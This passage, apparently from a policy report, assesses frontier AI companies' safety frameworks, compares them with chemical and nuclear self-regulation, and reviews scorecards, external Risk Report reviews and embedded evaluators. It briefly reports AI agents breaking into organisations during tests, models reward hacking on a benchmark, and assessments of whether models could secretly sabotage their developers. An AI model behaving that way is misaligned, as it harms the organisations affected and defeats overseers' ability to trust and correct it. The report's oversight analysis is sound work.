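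Companies aren't always quick, though. Karnofsky had pushed for the February changes for about a year and wished they had come much faster. Governments can also act quickly when they want to. In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" and wants Congress to set a clear procedure for such decisions.

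The same speed makes it easy to weaken a framework. According to ARI, all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, and "no external standard stood in the way". Karnofsky replies that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not to change policies in general. That is a sensible aim, but Anthropic's procedure does little to achieve it, because the same executives propose and the same board approves any change, whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. A company that wants to change a statute at least has to persuade people who don't work for it.

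### Guidance that stops short of a decision

Suppose a new model gives novices real help with some steps of making a biological weapon but not with others. NIST advises the company to measure the risk and stop if it is unacceptable, and SB 53 requires the company to publish how it assesses such risks. Neither settles whether the company may sell this model. ARI finds no existing or proposed US law that would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Anthropic's 2025 policy did settle that question for Claude Opus 4 by requiring stronger safeguards.

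But company frameworks are often vague too. In its current policy, Anthropic admits that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The company's advantage is that it employs someone to interpret the rule and make a decision. A regulator could also do that job, and Anthropic itself would prefer third parties to judge developers' safety arguments. Companies make these decisions now because official guidance is general, but that is a poor reason to leave the decisions with them.

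### A rule that wins time and staff

Anthropic calls its policy a "forcing function", meaning that a public requirement pushes the company to finish work it might otherwise put off. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, says that voluntary pauses were never a core goal. The hope was that a company would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of lacking a safeguard it had publicly called necessary.

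His best example is Anthropic's classifiers, which protect against jailbreaks that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, but they couldn't solve the problem alone. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints about blocked harmless requests, decided which customers to exempt, and made sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal and gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to get involved in decisions across the company.

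Anthropic also wrote a public report explaining why it believed these safeguards were adequate. Afterwards, when someone suggested changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to limit how much data could leave its systems at once, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights because the files are very large. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against sophisticated employees who had authorised access to the weights. At the next safety level, the goals seemed so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely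 to work or continue making ordinary improvements. Karnofsky concluded that a rule works best when its target is ambitious but achievable.

This evidence is unusually detailed, but it comes from Karnofsky, who worked for Anthropic and helped design the policy. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy, and he isn't sure that the work on jailbreaks was worth all the effort. If he is right that rules work best when their targets are achievable, they will do least about the dangers that call for protections a company can't easily provide.

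### Reputation, investors and lawsuits

A framework can also help a company commercially, by reassuring customers and perhaps by helping its lawyers after an accident. When Anthropic filed to sell shares, it devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks. These included lawsuits over harm caused by its own models (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) and a serious incident involving any frontier developer's model, which could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how a chemical company could use its membership of a safety programme to argue that it had followed accepted practice and so wasn't negligent.

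Older industries adopted safety codes for similar reasons. Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government thought lacked self-control, couldn't be trusted or were inherently unsafe.

Zhang expects shareholders to strengthen the commercial case for safety. She argues that once people's pensions depend on AI companies' share prices, investors will want to know that the companies can control their systems. She proposes a safety version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and often requires an independent auditor to verify them.

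But investors' interests differ somewhat from the public's. A shareholder can lose only the money invested, while a catastrophe could do far greater harm to other people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. thezvi thought that in the filing Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the company may not have expected investors to reward it for such sacrifices.

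### Leadership or capture

Karnofsky and METR also wanted the frameworks to serve as a trial for later regulation. The companies' voluntary practices would be the minimum if politicians came to favour strict rules, and might otherwise be the best anyone could get.

Anthropic says one of its policy's successes is that other developers adopted similar frameworks and governments later began to require them by law. GovAI also describes company frameworks as a foundation for these laws.

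Critics see the same history as regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. The three leading developers have each published a blueprint for federal legislation that could override state laws. ARI would accept only a narrow override, and only if the federal rules were strong.

Both sides can agree that companies influenced the laws, but they dispute whether legislators would have passed stricter ones without that influence, which is impossible to observe. Karnofsky offers a plausible account of how the influence works. In his experience, officials care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so they find it much easier to require something that companies already do. Companies can therefore keep a law mild without lobbying against it, by not adopting the practices it might otherwise have required. He accepts that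 legislators haven't come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses.

Regulatory capture doesn't explain everything. A company that wanted only weak rules would have little reason to call for third parties to judge its safety arguments, although Anthropic's call places no burden on it until someone acts on it. California also required incident reports, which Anthropic hadn't proposed. But the companies' influence can weaken future laws as well as inspire them. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, legislators lost their best example of a developer that had accepted such a rule. Karnofsky thought regulators might conclude that companies' safety recommendations were "cheap talk", or that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and he considered both conclusions mostly true.

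### Whether frameworks matter more than regulation

Some people say that frameworks matter more than regulation in practice, which is most plausible if they mean that frameworks govern more of a company's daily decisions. Testing this would require records of many decisions about tests, filters and access, and of the rules that staff consulted each time. Karnofsky's account is the closest thing available, and it covers only one company. It describes staff in several departments asking what the policy required of them, often about details that SB 53 doesn't address. But some of the largest decisions of 2026, such as OpenAI's pauses and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, seem to have depended more on executives' judgement than on a framework or a law.

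The claim could also mean that frameworks constrain companies more. The best evidence would be cases where a company wanted to go ahead but its own rules stopped it. Claude Opus 4 is a partial example, since Anthropic had to add safeguards but could still release the model. Karnofsky doesn't believe that a policy like Anthropic's will lead any frontier developer to pause or slow down much unilaterally. The US government did restrict Anthropic's models in June, so on present evidence the state has imposed the tighter constraint. But it used an older power, and the new AI laws haven't been in force long enough for a fair comparison.

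Whether frameworks reduce more risk is much harder to establish. Researchers would have to compare companies with and without them, and allow for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to adopt one. They would also need something to measure, because the catastrophes that frameworks are meant to prevent haven't happened. Anthropic's better defences against jailbreaks are evidence for the frameworks, and the break-ins by AI agents at companies with frameworks are evidence against them, but neither shows what would have happened without the frameworks. There is more evidence about self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries, which have practised it for decades.

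### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of six codes with more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it.

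Companies decided for themselves how much to improve. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association, but no outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

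In their 2000 study, King and Lenox used the pollution reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

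Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to the rest of their sector. This second result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm, but few firms joined or left, so that test could detect little. They therefore cautioned against concluding that the programme had made its members worse, but were more confident that it hadn't made them improve faster than non-members.

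Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half. Non-members' improvement sped up after the programme began, possibly because the programme drew public attention to them.

King and Lenox concluded that some companies had joined Responsible Care for the good reputation without doing the work. This is a familiar risk when a firm's failure harms the whole industry more than the firm itself. Lenox (2004) discusses the problem at length in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care.

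Later researchers disagreed about such programmes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 chemical plants, using statistical methods meant to correct for firms choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study and King and Lenox's among those that found voluntary programmes counterproductive, but also cite researchers who found them quite effective.

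The trade association eventually introduced outside verification and a system for disciplining members. King reports in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his later research seems to show a positive effect, with members more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. He has some stake in that finding because he believes his own criticism prompted the reforms.

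### The nuclear operators' institute

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO monitors their operating data, visits their plants and shares lessons among them. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes INPO's reviews as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

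The results look better than those of early Responsible Care. Camacho reports that the United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO's founding, and that a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. It is hard to know how much credit INPO deserves. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff and also mentions insurers and research bodies.

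INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox recount that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then made its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked regulatory action as well as embarrassment. It could also have trouble with insurance, because insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The commentator Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get cover. He adds that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, had in effect made the plants one another's insurers, so each operator had a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants.

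This arrangement is under some strain. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers tend to question anything that doesn't directly help them make money. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Nieh has defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO works partly because companies face the threat of official action, it could be a mistake to reduce that threat because INPO has succeeded.

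### What carries over to AI

AI developers share a reputation, much as chemical and nuclear companies do. That gives careful companies a reason to want common standards, but it also lets careless ones benefit from other companies' work. AI frameworks have the main weakness of the chemical industry's early Responsible Care program, since companies set many of their own targets and judge their own results. They are weaker in one way, because each developer writes its own code, whereas the chemical companies all had to adopt the same one.

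King and Lenox's study would be much harder to repeat for AI. They could test the chemical industry's claims because the law required factories to report their emissions. Researchers can also study chemical accidents, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran say cost the United States $3 billion to $5 billion a year (*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*). There are no comparable yearly figures on how close AI models have come to causing a catastrophe.

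The economics of nuclear power also made cooperation easier. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so they had less to lose by sharing what they learned. Avoiding an emergency shutdown could also save a plant around $10 million. AI companies compete intensely and keep many of their research methods secret. Some safety measures could save them money by preventing incidents, but others, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, add substantially to the cost of running a model. INPO developed its methods around large conventional reactors and is still working out how to adapt them to newer designs, whereas an AI equivalent would have to assess new models every few months.

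King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" with the power to impose penalties. In the nuclear industry, INPO knew the plants in detail and could pass what it knew to a regulator able to close them. In the American AI industry, METR has seen some of the companies' internal evidence but can't stop a model. California's attorney general can seek penalties but depends heavily on what the companies choose to write down.

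## How the frameworks and company conduct score in independent studies

Several groups have scored AI companies almost entirely from the documents the companies publish. Some scores measure how good a company's written framework is, and others measure whether the company does what it said it would. A company can do well on one type of score and badly on the other.

### Scoring the twelve frameworks

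The most detailed study of the documents comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that tested Z.ai's model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to score the twelve companies that METR compared. The criteria come from a model of good risk management that combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI. Three of the study's six authors had helped to write that model.

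The criteria cover four areas, which count equally towards the total:

- Risk identification is about whether the company classifies known risks, looks for new ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company accepts, and whether it turns that into thresholds someone could measure.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that a model won't cause harm by itself.
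- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who checks the work.

For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It got 0% if it didn't mention the practice, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, and two more then checked the results for consistency. This scoring makes the study stricter than METR's comparison, which recorded whether a framework contained an element. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, but none scored above 40% for them in this study.

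| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
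| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median total was 18%. Small differences mean little, because the scoring involves judgement and some figures vary within the paper. G42's governance score, for example, is 38% in the results and 42% in the discussion. G42's third place also warrants some caution because, as the paper discloses, SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

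Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. A company with the median score could therefore nearly triple it by adopting commitments its peers have already published. The gap is largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. Companies can model their risk committees and auditing on those of banks and nuclear operators. In risk analysis, even the combined best was only 28%, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

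On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers, so the leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies. But a company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a lot, since it may never have to keep the promise.

### Where the frameworks are weakest

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for having a dedicated risk executive, while Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, in which staff who don't run a process check whether it works. (One passage puts the number at nine, but five companies have scores above zero.) Without internal audit, a board depends largely on reports from the people whose work it oversees.

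Companies did almost as badly on finding risks they hadn't already thought of. Eight scored 0% and the other four scored 10%. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated programme for identifying new categories of risk, but the 2025 version has no equivalent.

No company stated what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable. As an example of such a limit, Stelling and colleagues suggest less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. OpenAI defines the size of a severe harm but not the probability it would accept. Measures against loss of control had a median score of 6%, mostly because companies described research they hoped to do.

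All twelve also scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Keeping that promise would cost far less than a new security system, so technical difficulty can't explain why it is missing.

### Why vague promises are hard to check

Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a promise that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts will succeed. A tester could show that a company had broken that promise, whereas a company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether it pauses or not.

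Their main conclusion is that the frameworks are better at helping companies develop their own methods than at helping outsiders hold companies to account. Flexible wording suits the first purpose because companies are still learning which practices work, but it is a bigger problem now that California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework.

Two companies loosened their wording during the study. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but in the August version it said only that it "may" do so. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds for cyber ability.

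Google DeepMind had set one threshold for automated research at about twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 of its framework changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also replaced the names of the company's three safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they reflected better understanding or a weaker commitment. Anthropic, by contrast, gave detailed reasons when it dropped its promise to pause.

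Stelling and colleagues judge AI risk management, which is only a few years old, against an ideal drawn from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. They call this benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural at this stage. They didn't score any airlines or nuclear operators, so the study doesn't show how far a real company in those industries would fall short of it.

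### The promises to the White House

There is less research on whether companies keep their promises. The closest thing to a systematic study covers the 2023 White House commitments, which are separate from the companies' own frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all sixteen companies that signed. A company got a point for an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence in its own public documents that it had done what the indicator described.

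The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored 0%, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere. A company could score 0% and still guard its models, since it has good reason to keep its security details secret from thieves. Some of the signatories also mostly don't develop models.

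Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it and still scored badly. The scores therefore measure public evidence of compliance rather than compliance itself. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, also co-wrote the California report behind the "trust but verify" argument, and the team recommends that future commitments require companies to disclose how they meet them. This helps explain why the team counted a lack of disclosure as a failure, though it doesn't undermine the scores.

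The study also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. Many of the indicators, such as publishing safety research or running a bug bounty, are things a large AI company might have done anyway.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covers both documents and conduct. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven experts graded them in six areas. These are the overall grades and the three areas closest to the subject of the frameworks:

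| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The grades for risk assessment are the most useful evidence on conduct, because reviewers looked at tests the companies had run. No company had carried out an uplift trial on the flagship model under review, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use" of the model.

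Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they lowered the company's grade for its conduct, because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases.

The reviewers were also troubled that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

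Grades in the index are harder to trace to particular failings than those in SaferAI's study, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, not every reviewer graded every area, and the individual grades are confidential. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety frameworks, but each got a D- in that area, partly because reviewers gave them credit for their safety teams.

The index isn't fully independent of SaferAI's work either, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade the frameworks. The two still disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta described its threat scenarios and monitoring after release more explicitly, while the institute's reviewers preferred Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard covering conduct more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

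The Future of Life Institute has strong views on AI and runs public campaigns about it. In November it promoted the statement against Anthropic, the company it had ranked first. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could manage its risks well and still lose credit on both.

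Mistral, which came last, objected that the method doesn't suit a developer of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly valid, because a company can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models and did better, and Mistral could still have published the framework it promised at Seoul.

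### Grok 4's missing model card

A missing system card is one of the few broken promises that outsiders can spot. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, another name for a system card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. They scored xAI's framework at face value, so this failure didn't lower its score. xAI's 75% for public disclosure of risks was among the highest.

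In California, a large developer that skips its transparency report now risks a penalty as well as criticism. Publishing on time is a fairly low standard, though, because a prompt report can still omit important tests. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026 with what thezvi, in *AI #190*, called a "robust safety report", although he had not yet reviewed it in detail.

### What the scores miss

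Scores based on public documents will overrate a company that writes a clear framework and ignores it, and underrate one that protects its models well but publishes very little. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which is which. Scorers can also penalise candour by accident. When Anthropic published a list of its own lapses in 2024, it gave critics evidence that a more secretive company would have withheld.

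A framework may be inadequate even if the company follows it faithfully. SaferAI gave credit for having a capability threshold but could not tell whether the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model in time. A company could also earn points for promising an outside audit and then hire a weak auditor.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest framework scores, yet their models broke into real organisations during tests. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a company can contain its models. The break-ins don't make the frameworks useless, because these companies test some of the most capable models and so have more chances to fail this way.

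Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. The safety start-up Gray Swan has launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks of how models behave, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing. Google DeepMind has one framework for all its models, so a score for that framework couldn't show these differences between them.

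These tests have limits too, because they can't show whether a company protects its weights or whether its executives listen to their safety staff. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has developed benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies whose models it tests. Nvidia's models did badly, so the results show no obvious sign of favouritism.

### Which frameworks have changed since

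Of the five leading developers in SaferAI's study, only OpenAI still has the same published framework, which it is now rewriting. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all replaced theirs in 2026, as did Microsoft. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July, so the study's figures are best read as a record of the earlier texts.

Anthropic's score would probably change the most. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and gave it 100% for specifying how often the company would test its models. Version 3.4 has no such schedule. Anthropic has also given up the pause commitment, for which it scored 50%, but it could gain points for its Risk Reports and the new rules on external review. It's hard to say whether its total would rise or fall.

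The institute's grades are newer, but they rest on evidence collected by 3 June 2026, so they don't reflect version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the break-in at Hugging Face, or the monitoring OpenAI introduced afterwards. The White House scores are the oldest of the three, because Wang and colleagues used nothing published after 2024.

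## What outsiders can check and enforce

A bad score can embarrass a company, but it can't force the company to explain itself or change its practices. To hold a company to account, outsiders have to learn what it did, judge that against a standard, get an explanation from the company, and impose a consequence if the explanation isn't good enough.

If a company promises to test a model for signs of sabotage before staff use it widely and then skips the test, outsiders can't object until somebody tells them. If the company promised to test only "where appropriate", outsiders may be unable to show that it broke its promise. Even if they can show this, they still need someone with the power to demand an explanation and act on it.

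| Channel | Learn | Judge | Obtain an answer | Impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External review of a Risk Report | More than the public sees | By the quality of the company's argument | Up to the company | Embarrassment |
| Embedded evaluators | A great deal at Anthropic, less at OpenAI | By the evaluator's own criteria | Up to the company | Embarrassment |
| Whistleblowers | What one employee knows | Left to whoever receives the report | SB 53 requires updates on internal reports | Only if an authority acts |
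| Allegations under SB 53 | Public documents | By the company's own framework | Usually a press statement | Only if the attorney general sues |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Evidence the state can demand | By general consumer and nuisance law | OpenAI must answer in court | Court orders and penalties, if the state wins |
| The European Commission | Documents and its own tests | By the AI Act | Compulsory | Fines, restrictions or a recall |

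### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version would leave out. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and thought Anthropic generally presented the evidence clearly.

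The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, though it did not find that the risk was high. The criticism is still important because the newer kind of framework depends on the company making a good argument.

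Anthropic's policy attached no consequence to the criticism. The model had also been in use for about three months by then. METR's two reviews of the August report came out on 20 October and 5 November, shortly before the period when the next report was due. Reviews this late can improve the next report but have little influence on the release they examine.

The reviewers also had to rely on evidence that readers couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's February report drew heavily on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it from the public.

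Anthropic normally chooses its reviewers. Even when its Long-Term Benefit Trust demands a review, the choice of reviewer stays within the company's governance. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before they act. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. A joint exercise like this makes it easier to compare companies, but all four took part voluntarily.

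### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

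Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, with similar rights to publish. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first, so "independent evaluators" of the same company can have very different freedom to publish their findings.

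Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The companies' concern is reasonable, since attackers can target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

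METR's arrangement achieves much of the first step. It also lets METR publish conclusions Anthropic dislikes, which most outside testers can't do. But METR can't order Anthropic to delay a model, and there is no agreed standard for when a delay is warranted.

### What OpenAI has delivered

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

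| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with restrictions on publishing what staff say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
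| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

What Apollo can publish depends on the detailed terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo that the company skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The public would then know that OpenAI had withheld something, but might not know what it was.

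thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. He thought it plausible that OpenAI was meeting its weaker commitment under the White House Accord. More work may follow, including a second project with Transluce in early 2027 that would look at how test results affect release decisions.

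None of the four projects is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so all four could succeed and the public could still not know whether the company had kept to its framework. For accountability, this gap is more serious than the lack of Slack access.

### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it still needs companies to give it access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. A financially independent evaluator can therefore still have a reason to avoid offending AI companies. Donations help evaluators stay financially independent, and METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026,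 but few evaluators can expect that much.

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the job well, but a damaging report would put more than its evaluation fee at risk.

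It isn't obvious what could replace company money as funding for evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose all their financial ties and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. It also recommends a waiting period for staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits, and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

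### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and his co-authors define a frontier AI audit as rigorous checking by a third party with secure access to non-public information. They argue that publishing more documents can't replace audits, because companies have good reasons to keep some details confidential and ordinary readers can't interpret others. An audit should cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes decisions.

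They propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

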